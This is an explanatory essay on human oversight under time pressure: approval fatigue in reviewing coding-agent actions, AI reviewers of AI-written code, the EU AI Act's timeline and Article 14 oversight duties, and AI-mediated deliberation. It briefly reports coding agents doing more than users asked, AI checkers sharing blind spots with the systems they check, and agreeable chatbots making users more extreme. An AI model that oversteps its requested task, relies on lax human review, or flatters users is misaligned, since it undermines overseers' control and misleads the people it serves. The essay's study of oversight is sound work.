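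Programmers call this decline approval fatigue, but fatigue seems to be the smaller part of the problem. About 83% of the testers approved the dangerous request even early in the session. The decline may also look steeper than it was, because testers who approve everything without reading get through more requests. Unless Anthropic chose at random when to show the dangerous request, these testers would be overrepresented among those who saw it late.

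The testers knew that Anthropic was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, but they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Programmers might take more care with code they depend on, or less care after months in which every request turned out to be fine.

Many requests also don't give people enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including a few of those 80, the request showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the user's files, so looking at it for longer wouldn't have helped much.

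*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust. People may approve out of habit or fatigue, or because they need to get on with their work.

This kind of approval may provide little protection. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a programmer spends five seconds on each request. If the programmer catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, they would have to review about 7,350 requests on average to stop one dangerous action, which would take more than ten hours.

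### Reviewing plans or reviewing steps

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them for approval, but only 3% of single actions.

A programmer knows what the task is for, so they can often tell from a plan that the agent has misunderstood it. Judging a single command may require technical knowledge that the programmer lacks, or facts that the approval request doesn't include. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of edits give people the most information, while most approval requests in products show one line of raw command.

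The 39% shows that people were reading the plans. It doesn't prove that they are good at spotting danger in them, since their reason for most rejections may have been that they wanted the work done differently. In ten minutes, a programmer can glance at 200 actions for three seconds each or read one plan properly, and reading the plan seems the better use of the time.

But approving a plan doesn't guarantee the agent will follow it. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they had asked for while staying within their permissions. The study suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could reverse the action. A person could then approve the plan, let the agent take reversible steps on its own, and look closely at the few that are hard to undo. People might read those requests if they were rare, though Anthropic's experiment didn't test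 this.

Programmers have proposed something similar for finished code. Agarwal and colleagues analysed thousands of blog posts and online discussions to build a theory of how AI affects code review. Some of the writers want automated checks for routine changes and human sign-off only for important ones. They expect this to reduce delays, and think requiring people to examine everything would increase them. Agarwal and colleagues present these opinions as hypotheses to test.

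Earlier research found that larger changes tend to get a lower proportion of useful comments from reviewers. So even when people make fewer decisions, it seems best to keep what they have to read short, and to ask them about the purpose of the work and its serious risks.

### Who pays for the review

The company that doubled its output both gained from writing code faster and paid for the reviewing. In open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, a contributor can save time by using an agent and leave a volunteer to find out whether the code works.

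Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with experience of code review in 31 countries. Of these, 77.8% had seen more changes needing review since AI-written changes became common in their projects. One respondent described a submission that saves its author ten minutes but takes an hour of the reviewer's time, a net loss of 50 minutes.

The respondents said they were stricter with AI-written code. When a change was described as reorganising code without altering what it does, and it passed the automated tests, 52.3% were likely to accept a human-written version without further explanation, but only 19.7% were likely to accept an AI-written one. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller, because the two questions were worded slightly differently and the AI question always came second. Survey answers can also differ from behaviour,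 and Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more agent-written code as they gained experience.

Most respondents wanted contributors to do more of the work before asking for a review, but didn't want to ban AI-written changes. Two thirds expected a change to pass its automated tests first, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. About 65% were more likely to postpone or skip reviewing a change if it came with a vague, AI-generated description, and 51% if it was very large and the author hadn't divided it into clear parts.

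They also proposed rules for whole projects, such as limiting how many AI-written changes a contributor may have open at once or requiring evidence suited to the risk. For a database change, for example, that evidence could be a plan for undoing it. A limit leaves fewer changes to review, and better evidence shortens each review, so both reduce the reviewers' work without hiring anyone. Such rules could also put off newcomers, though Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers were willing to consider a newcomer's AI-written change if the newcomer answered questions and could show that they had tested it.

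### Machines that check machines

If people can't read all the code, another AI can review it. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI reviewers find bugs. They collected past code changes with bugs that people later confirmed and fixed, then gave each original change to an AI without telling it that the change contained a bug.

In 1,000 code changes from public projects, the best AI reviewer's five most important comments identified the known bug 71.9% of the time. A model the same company released about five months earlier scored 47.7%. The best reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging the change and 64.2% of those discovered only afterwards. The second result is impressive because the original reviews had failed to stop those bugs.

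The AI reviewers did much worse on code from inside a large company, where scores fell by up to 25.5%. More of the bugs there could be recognised only with information about other parts of the system. Large changes that mixed several kinds of work were also harder to review, and some AI reviewers relied on misleading descriptions of what a change did. The test doesn't measure how many false alarms the reviewers raised, and it leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

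Naito objected to AI that checks AI because people must then verify the checker. But a company can spend weeks testing a checker before relying on it, whereas a programmer has only a few seconds for each permission request. If the company tries the checker on 100 of its own past bugs and the checker finds 72, the checker's true detection rate is probably within about nine percentage points of 72%. Yang and colleagues recommend that companies build such tests from their own code and keep monitoring quality, because the models change quickly.

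Someone independent also needs to do the testing. Anthropic sells both the agent and the automated check, and it reports that the check did far better than the human testers. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The AI that writes the code and the AI that checks it may also share blind spots, particularly if they are versions of the same model. The two-person crews in Skitka's flight simulator missed as many events as people flying alone, and two similar AIs could likewise fail together. Yang's test provides little evidence about this, since its code changes go back to 2015 and people must have made many of the bugs.

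A team also doesn't learn its code by having a checker review it. Many of the programmers whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analysed fear that teams who stop reading their code closely will gradually stop understanding it. If they are right, automated review saves time now, but later decisions that need a person will take longer because that person will first have to work out what the existing code does.

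## The EU AI Act: a law made while the technology changed

Code reviewers can fall behind within weeks, but a parliament takes years to make a law, and the technology may change before it votes. The European Union's AI Act is a good case to study because officials recorded the date of nearly every step.

*Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the Act as the world's first binding law to cover AI in general. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applications or assesses people for credit.

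### From proposal to law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then have to agree on a text.

The Commission began by publishing a discussion paper in February 2020 and asking the public to comment. It received 1,215 responses, 84% of them from EU countries (European Commission, 2021). It also wrote an impact assessment comparing options from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) calls AI "a fast evolving family of technologies", so the drafters knew the technology would change.

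The dates in the table come mainly from the Council of the EU (2024), from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, and from the European Parliament's list of opinions from national parliaments.

| Date | Step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | A draft text and an impact assessment |
| June to December 2021 | Five chambers of national parliaments and three EU bodies send opinions | Objections and expert advice |
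| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | A widely used product that fitted the draft badly |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its position | A plan to regulate general-purpose AI later |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | Duties for general-purpose models and new rights for citizens |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and the Council reach a deal | A compromise text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Dates from which each part will apply |
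| 27 July 2026 | An amendment enters into force | Later dates for high-risk systems and two new bans |

Two more national chambers sent opinions, Italy's in April 2022 and France's in April 2023. Of these ten opinions, only the French one came after ChatGPT's release, so nearly all the formal advice concerned earlier AI.

### What ChatGPT changed

The proposal contained what a European Parliament summary calls a "single future-proof definition of AI", which was broad enough to cover ChatGPT. But the draft classified systems by their intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no particular purpose. The same chatbot can write a poem or rank job applicants. According to Reuters' *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023), the 108-page proposal used the word "chatbot" once, and generative AI still did not feature prominently in legislators' plans in February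 2023.

The Council adopted its position six days after ChatGPT's release. It was already aware of general-purpose AI, but the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023) explains that the Council wanted to set some of the requirements through implementing acts, detailed rules that the Commission writes after a law has passed.

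Parliament had not yet voted and could still change its text. Members postponed a committee vote due on 26 April 2023 so they could reconsider, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* reported at the time. The political groups agreed on extra requirements for general-purpose systems on 27 April, although Agence Europe reports that some members would have preferred a separate law. On 11 May, the committees approved the text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions.

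The final Act places transparency and copyright duties on the makers of general-purpose models. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) also credits Parliament with adding assessments of how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, and a right for citizens to complain and receive explanations of decisions.

The legislators had about a year between ChatGPT's release and the final deal. That was enough time to notice and debate the question, partly because, unlike a Patriot crew, they could move their own deadlines. But they added the rules for general-purpose models after the public consultation and the impact assessment, so these rules received less scrutiny than the rest of the Act.

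### The amendment of 2026

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By then, companies were supposed to have technical standards explaining in detail how to comply, and each country was supposed to have authorities to check that they did. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the standards, the authorities and the guidance were all late. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still drafts in July 2026.

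The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, according to a timeline by AI CERTs, a certification company. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that talks between Parliament and the Council failed on 29 April and succeeded on 7 May after nine hours. Because the old deadline was close, the amendment entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication instead of the usual twenty. Legislators used 250 of the 256 days between the Commission's proposal and the old deadline.

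Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, has until 2 August 2028. If the dates don't change again, the rules for hiring software will start to apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

The delay also allows more systems to qualify for a permanent exemption. A company that sells a high-risk system before the rules start can generally keep selling the same design without meeting them, as long as it makes no significant changes. Hiring software that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the rules.

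The amendment left most of the Act unchanged, so the National Law Review fairly warns companies against treating it as a broad pause. But it did weaken a duty that was already in force. Organisations had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that learning, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, is therefore not quite right to claim that nothing already in force was rolled back.

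### How far AI advanced in the same months

A measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, allows a rough comparison between the pace of the law and the pace of the technology. METR's researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and record how often an AI agent completes each one. They then fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a person needs, at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. Because the horizon describes how hard a task is for people, an agent with a two-hour horizon would usually finish a two-hour task much faster than a person.

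*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The growth over any period is then:

growth = 2^(elapsed time / doubling time)

The Act took just over 39 months to get from proposal to entry into force. With a doubling time of seven months, that is 5.6 doublings, or growth of about 48-fold. METR's more exact doubling time of 196 days, about six and a half months, gives 6.1 doublings, or growth of about 69-fold. METR's confidence interval runs from 162 to 223 days, which is consistent with growth of between about 40-fold and 170-fold.

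Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. At those rates, the horizon would grow about 13-fold or 44-fold in the 16 months by which the amendment delayed the rules for hiring software. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue that long, and METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

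Individual measurements are also imprecise. One of the measure's main developers (METR, 2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR first estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. When METR changed its set of tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The overall trend is more reliable, because horizons have grown so much since 2019 that errors of this size hardly alter it.

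Even a perfect measurement of the trend could not show that the Act is out of date, because software is only one field and AI advances at different rates in others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, and that self-driving improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year, which would be about fourfold growth over 39 months. Agents also do worse on messier tasks than on METR's mostly tidy ones, and the Act mostly concerns messy settings such as hiring, schools and border control.

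A law goes out of date when its rules miss a serious danger or demand something pointless. A ban on social scoring applies equally to models with ten-minute and ten-hour time horizons. ChatGPT exposed a gap because it had no single purpose, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

It would be more useful to measure how long a gap in the law lasts. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. Whether that was too slow depends on how much harm the duties would have prevented in those months, which nobody has measured.

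### Slow parliaments and fast governments

The political theorist William Scheuerman argued in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) that liberal constitutions assume legislators will debate slowly and write general rules for the future, while the executive reacts quickly to events. This division works as long as the rules stay useful for many years. When society changes faster, the rules go out of date sooner, and legislators are tempted to give the executive broad powers to fill in or change the details. The executive can thus gain power without a constitutional amendment.

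In *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, a research proposal from Aarhus University, Van Kersbergen presents this as a dilemma. Democracies can bypass their procedures to decide faster, or keep them and solve problems too late. Either choice may increase people's disenchantment with democracy. Van Kersbergen also complains that work like Scheuerman's has been too theoretical to inspire solid empirical research.

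The AI Act only partly supports Scheuerman's argument. The Council's December 2022 plan was a good example of what he feared, because it would have left the Commission to decide what general-purpose models must do. Parliament wrote the main duties into the law instead. The 2026 amendment strengthened the Commission in some ways, for example by giving its AI Office sole responsibility for supervising more systems, but took away some of its powers to write detailed rules.

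The contrast between slow legislators and a fast executive also doesn't fit the later years well. The legislators had finished by the summer of 2024, but two years later the standards bodies and national authorities responsible for the details still weren't ready, so Parliament and the Council had to pass another law quickly. The EU is an imperfect test of the theory, though, because its executive also drafts its laws.

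William Connolly, another political theorist, was more hopeful about speed. A chapter in E-IR's collection *Time, Temporality and Global Politics* cites his book *Neuropolitics* (2002) for the view that acceleration could be good for democracy. Connolly argued that slow societies can protect old hierarchies and exclusions. When life changes quickly, people meet other ways of living and find it harder to believe that their own is the only natural one. New movements can also form and find allies sooner.

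ChatGPT offers some support for this. According to Van Kersbergen, it reached 100 million users within two months, so many people could try it while Parliament was still debating the law. If it had spread slowly among specialists, members might have felt less pressure to deal with it. But according to the E-IR chapter, ideas that need time to develop get pushed aside when everything else moves quickly. It seems plausible that speed can both bring a question to the public's attention and leave too little time to answer it well.

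In *The 30-Day problem* (2026), Lorna Enow, a public-policy student at Oxford, calls the choice between speed and democracy "a false binary". She starts from a Pentagon directive of January 2026 requiring the military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. She argues that slow deliberation exposes risks that rushed governments overlook, and cites the AI Act's treatment of bias, transparency and accountability. She also points out that the Act saves time by setting requirements for whole categories of AI, so officials don't have to approve each use of a low-risk system.

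These are good points, but Enow's essay is short and doesn't compare how fast and slow countries fared. Her example is also weaker than it looks, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems had not started to apply when she wrote. One of her main remedies is to let standing expert bodies make quick technical decisions within limits that elected representatives set. This is close to the transfer of power that Scheuerman described. It may be the best arrangement available, but voters would still give up some control in exchange for speed.

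### What Article 14 requires

The Act is itself a set of rules made slowly in advance for machines that act quickly. Article 14 deals with the people who supervise those machines. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
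- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

An explanatory passage of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that systems should help overseers make "informed decisions" about whether, when and how to intervene.

The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks matter because the pairs in Skitka's flight simulator worked side by side and did no better than individuals. However, one of the two may be the system's operator, and both might be looking at the same blurred image. The rule also doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or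 a deportation, if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum review time per case or a maximum caseload. Suppose an employer gives its recruiters a warning about automation bias, a button to reject the software's advice, and 20 seconds per applicant. A court might decide that nobody can oversee the system "effectively" at that pace, but the employer couldn't tell from the text. The warning would help only partly, since similar training in Skitka's experiments did not reduce omission errors.

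### Whether the duty does more harm than good

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, makes a more serious criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required of them. The policies then do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can buy the system, appoint someone to watch it, and blame that person when it fails. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start using it.

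Part of this criticism applies to the Act, because a company can point to its human overseer when customers or courts ask about safety. But the Act also requires high-risk systems to meet requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 presents oversight as especially relevant to risks that remain after those measures. This makes the oversight requirement more reasonable, though the remaining errors may also be the hardest for people to spot.

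Dropping the duty could be worse, because someone has to be able to stop a system that is plainly malfunctioning, and people who receive a bad decision need somebody with the authority to change it. A recruiter who catches only a third of the software's mistakes may still help the applicants concerned. Green's strongest point is that nobody should count a human overseer as a safeguard until someone has tested what that person catches.

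European guidance so far mostly describes what organisations should provide. A guideline from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. Practitioners quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warn that oversight won't solve every problem, because it depends on people having enough "AI literacy, training and authority" to question the system. They don't mention time, which even a well-trained person with full authority would need.

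*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers ways regulators could check compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments that test whether oversight works. A checklist can establish that the system has a stop button and that staff have taken a course, but only an experiment can show how many errors the staff catch.

Such an experiment may take less work than it seems. Suppose reviewers catch about 80% of errors, and a regulator wants to measure this rate to within eight percentage points. That takes about 100 planted errors. If testers plant one in every 20 cases, so that the reviewers don't come to expect them, the reviewers have to review 2,000 cases. At five minutes each, this takes about 167 hours, but 1,900 of the cases are real ones that they would have reviewed anyway. The planted errors add only about eight hours, plus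 the time to prepare them.

A large bank could do this every year, but a small firm with 200 job applicants a year would need almost ten years to collect enough cases. It would have to rely on tests that the provider had run elsewhere, perhaps with better-trained or less busy reviewers. Nobody can yet test how Article 14 works in practice, because the amendment postponed it.

### Faster ways to change the rules

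Legislators can save time by leaving technical details to standards written by the European standards organisations. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. This division of labour makes sense because engineers know more about testing software than members of Parliament do. But experts from large companies have more time to attend the drafting meetings than volunteers from small charities, and few voters will ever hear of the meetings. A technical committee could also end up deciding how many errors an overseer may miss, which is partly a question of values. And standards can take longer to write than the law they support, as the delay of 2026 shows.

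A second method is the delegated act, which lets the Commission supplement a law or change its less essential parts. The Act presumes, for instance, that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law. Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but can't rewrite it. They normally have three months to object and can ask for three more.

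The amendment requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product-safety laws protect people well enough to limit some of the Act's requirements for AI in products. The requirements it may limit include Article 14, on human oversight. This could spare companies duplicate paperwork without making anyone less safe. But members of the public who followed the debate on human oversight in 2023 would have to follow a technical text in 2027 to find out where the duty still applies.

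Passing a full law is more open, but parts of that process are hidden too. Portugal's detailed comments on the proposal, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), are marked as restricted to a specific group of recipients. Anyone outside that group would have needed to obtain the document before they could answer Portugal's objections at the time.

Review clauses require officials to reconsider a law on a schedule. The Commission must consider every year whether the Act's list of banned practices needs changing. The amendment refers to this review when it adds bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Parliament and the Council both had to approve the new bans, so this route involves more public scrutiny than a delegated act.

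Reopening a law for one change also lets people push for others. AI Law Wiki reports that the same amendment exempted machinery from double regulation after lobbying by the German chancellor. The Commission must now write equivalent safety requirements into the separate law on machinery, so the exemption may not weaken protection much.

A review also needs information about how the law is working. Providers of high-risk systems have to monitor their products after selling them, and the Commission was going to require a standard template for their monitoring plans. The amendment replaced it with a voluntary template, due by September 2027. This gives companies more flexibility, but if they record errors and human interventions differently, officials will find it harder to tell whether oversight is working across the industry.

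## Using AI to speed up public deliberation

The EU's legislators took more than three years to pass the AI Act. If AI could help large numbers of people hear each other, draft proposals and reach agreement faster, public decisions might keep up with machines without becoming less informed.

The French political philosopher Bertrand de Jouvenel described the basic obstacle in *The Chairman's Problem* (1961). Everyone at a meeting may have an equal right to speak, but the chairman has limited time to share out. If 100 people speak for five minutes each, the meeting takes over eight hours. If a million people do, it takes about nine and a half years without a break. A million people in groups of five could all speak for five minutes within half an hour, but each would hear only four others.

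Reading is faster than listening, but still too slow for one person to take in everything a large public writes. If a million people each wrote a comment of 100 words, one person reading at 238 words a minute, a typical speed for reading English silently, would need 292 days without a break to read them all. A thousand readers could finish in seven hours, but each would have seen only a thousandth of the comments. They would then have to tell each other what they had found, so a person or a machine has to summarise the comments.

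An official could also read a random sample of the comments. If 2% of the writers hold some view, it has a 99.8% chance of appearing in 300 randomly chosen comments, which take about two hours to read. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of comments. But a fact that only one writer in 10,000 mentions has about a 3% chance of appearing. People whose comments weren't read may also feel, with some justification, that they were ignored.

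### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe an AI system that writes a statement for a group to agree on. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. For each question, the procedure goes like this:

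1. Each member of a small group, usually of five people, has five minutes to write an opinion in private.
2. A language model writes many possible group statements based on these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the statements.
4. The system uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election, and shows the leading statements to the group.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, which decides the winner.
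6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the group ranks those too.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, explain that the elections use the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs and prevents near-identical ones from splitting the vote.

### What the experiments found

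In all, 5,734 people in the UK took part. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs, and a professional mediator might have done better. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but people endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length.

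The researchers also asked participants whether they agreed with a position on each issue, before and after the deliberation, and calculated:

group agreement = | % who agree − % who disagree |

Group agreement rose by about eight points on average. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60, so one person joining the majority adds 40 points. The average rise is therefore equivalent to about one person changing sides in every five groups, or one participant in 25.

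People who only read each other's opinions, without a group statement, did not converge, so something about the mediation seems to have helped. It may not have been the AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

The machine's statements reflected minority as well as majority opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions about that much weight. After the critiques, that weight rose to 36%.

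In April and May 2023, the researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people selected to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony or fact-finding phase. The machine doesn't check facts either, so a badly informed group could agree on a statement that reflects its mistakes.

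A round took about 15 minutes per question. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, whereas the human mediators needed several minutes. But participants still had to write, read, rank and criticise, so the machine mostly saved the mediator's time. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI mediators in general.

Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five, but they suggest that newer models could process a thousand opinions at once. With five opinions per summary, reducing a million opinions to one statement takes nine rounds of summarising. If a minority's point has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has a 39% chance of surviving all nine. With a thousand opinions per summary, two rounds are enough, and the point's chance of surviving both is 81%. This assumes that a summary of a thousand opinions is as faithful as a summary of five, which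 is doubtful.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some critics object to a machine that aims for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that this may conflict with Habermas's own theory, because Habermas did not think people should organise deliberation around reaching consensus. It also cites Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who argue that such technical solutions take the politics out of political questions. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it is fair, even if they don't share every view in it.

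Another method produces several statements instead of one. Revel and Pénigaud describe Generative Social Choice, a system by Fish and colleagues that represents groups in proportion to their size. If 100 people are to get five statements, any 20 of them with sufficiently similar views should have one that represents them. The mathematical guarantee depends on the language model predicting people's preferences correctly. People would still have to choose between the five statements or negotiate a compromise.

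Tessler and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of private mediation. The participants never met, so they could not read each other's faces or get to know each other. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen human relationships in deliberation. A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), limits the machine's role to finding common ground and assumes that other vital parts of deliberation happen elsewhere.

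### Which parts can go faster

In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) support using AI in public deliberation but call deliberation "inherently slow". They think people should use AI to make information easier to get, but not to shorten the work of understanding other people, updating beliefs and reaching an accommodation. The table applies this distinction to the main tasks.

| Task | What AI can do quickly | What still takes people time |
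|---|---|---|
| Collecting views | Interview thousands of people at once | Working out what they think |
| Translating | Translate every comment | Checking disputed terms |
| Sorting and summarising | Group similar comments and describe them | Checking what the summary left out |
| Drafting | Write several versions of a proposal | Reading them and raising objections |
| Understanding others | Show what opponents believe and why | Taking their reasons seriously |
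| Changing one's mind | Ask questions and offer counterarguments | Thinking them over |
| Accepting a result | Show how each contribution affected it | Coming to terms with losing |

Speeding up some of the tasks can only help so much. If a share p of the total time goes on tasks that AI makes k times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a citizens' assembly takes ten weeks. The staff spend six of them collecting, translating, summarising and drafting, and the members spend the other four listening to experts and each other. If AI does the staff's work 100 times as fast, the assembly still takes just over four weeks, so the whole process is about 2.5 times as fast. Making the AI ten times faster again would save less than half a day. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

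The limit depends on whether the last three tasks in the table can be done faster. Participants in Tessler's experiments said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%. Some people can therefore change their minds, at least slightly, within 15 minutes. But every group had about the same amount of time, and the researchers asked for people's positions straight after the session, so the experiments can't show whether more time would have changed more minds or whether the changes lasted. A better test would randomly assign groups to 15 minutes, two hours or two weekends with the same information, then ask for their views again a month later.

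Enríquez and colleagues also cite evidence that some of the slowness is avoidable. People often think their opponents are more extreme than they are, and a study by Braley and colleagues found more agreement across party lines after people saw accurate charts of what others believed. In another experiment, people became less extreme after an AI asked them to explain the arguments for their own position, even though it gave them no new information. Seeing a chart or answering a few questions needn't take long.

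A badly designed assistant could have the opposite effect. According to research that Enríquez and colleagues cite, chatbots that agree with their users make them more extreme and more certain, and the users tend not to notice the bias. People might also let the AI form their opinions for them, which would save time only by skipping the deliberation.

### What summaries leave out

Reber (2025) points out in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* that researchers know much more about how to evaluate translations than summaries of political debates. A translator has to keep the meaning of every sentence, but a summariser has to decide which sentences matter, and people on different sides of the debate will disagree about that.

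Enríquez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, which found that language models' summaries under-represented minority views and changed with the order of the comments. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 people commenting on a transit plan, 200 of whom are worried about its effect on an immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might file their concern under "community impact" or drop it. A random sample of 300 comments would include about six from those 200 people, so someone who had read it could notice that the summary didn't mention the neighbourhood.

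The rule for choosing representative opinions also matters. On the platform Pol.is, which Taiwan used to gather public views on regulating Uber, people submit short opinions and vote on each other's. Software groups people who vote alike and can identify opinions with support in every group. Revel and Pénigaud give an example of such a "bridging" rule. If 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another, the rule favours the second. With equal numbers in each party, however, 45% of people approve of the first and only 32.5% of the second. There are good reasons to prefer either one, but a participant who sees only the winner can't tell that anyone chose between them.

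### From public input to a decision

Weinberg reports that AI helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long public comments on a contested land-use issue, which would previously have been impossible for a city government. "Impossible" seems too strong, since one person could have read the comments in about 84 hours if they averaged 300 words, though sorting them would have taken longer. AI may mostly save a city money, but it could let a country use a million comments that it would otherwise ignore.

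Ireland offers a clearer example of public deliberation that changed a decision, although the process didn't use AI. *The Algorithmic Hand* (Peixoto, 2025) describes how an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens made recommendations that shaped the country's referendum on abortion. The assembly discussed abortion over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, and in May 2018 voters approved lifting the constitutional ban.

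AI might have shortened the year between the assembly's last weekend and the vote. But during that year a parliamentary committee examined the recommendations and the public argued about them, which gave millions of people who had not taken part in the assembly time to catch up. Peixoto notes that the recommendations gained political force only when voters ratified them.

Peixoto's larger complaint is that governments often ignore what deliberating citizens tell them. Summarising citizens' views faster doesn't oblige governments to act on them. He hopes AI will help citizens organise, so that governments find them harder to ignore.

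By making organising easier, AI could also produce more decisions than voters can handle. The political scientist David Altman (2026) warns in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that AI can draft a citizens' initiative in seconds and help its supporters collect signatures. Voters might read an AI summary and feel informed without understanding the trade-offs. AI would then cut the time each decision takes but increase the number of decisions, which could leave voters worse off overall.

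Altman proposes a compulsory cooling-off period for public debate after an initiative qualifies for the ballot and before the vote. As a warning, he cites Qatar, which held a constitutional referendum in November 2024 a few weeks after announcing it. The measure passed with 90.6% of the vote. Governments can evidently rush a vote without AI, so the proposal would be useful regardless of AI. It would also delay popular reforms, which is a serious drawback if people are suffering under the existing law.

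### AI representatives

A more radical idea is to let AI deliberate for people. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a company whose AI gets permits for a construction project before the many people it will displace can respond democratically. They suggest that AI representatives could negotiate limits on such projects in real time.

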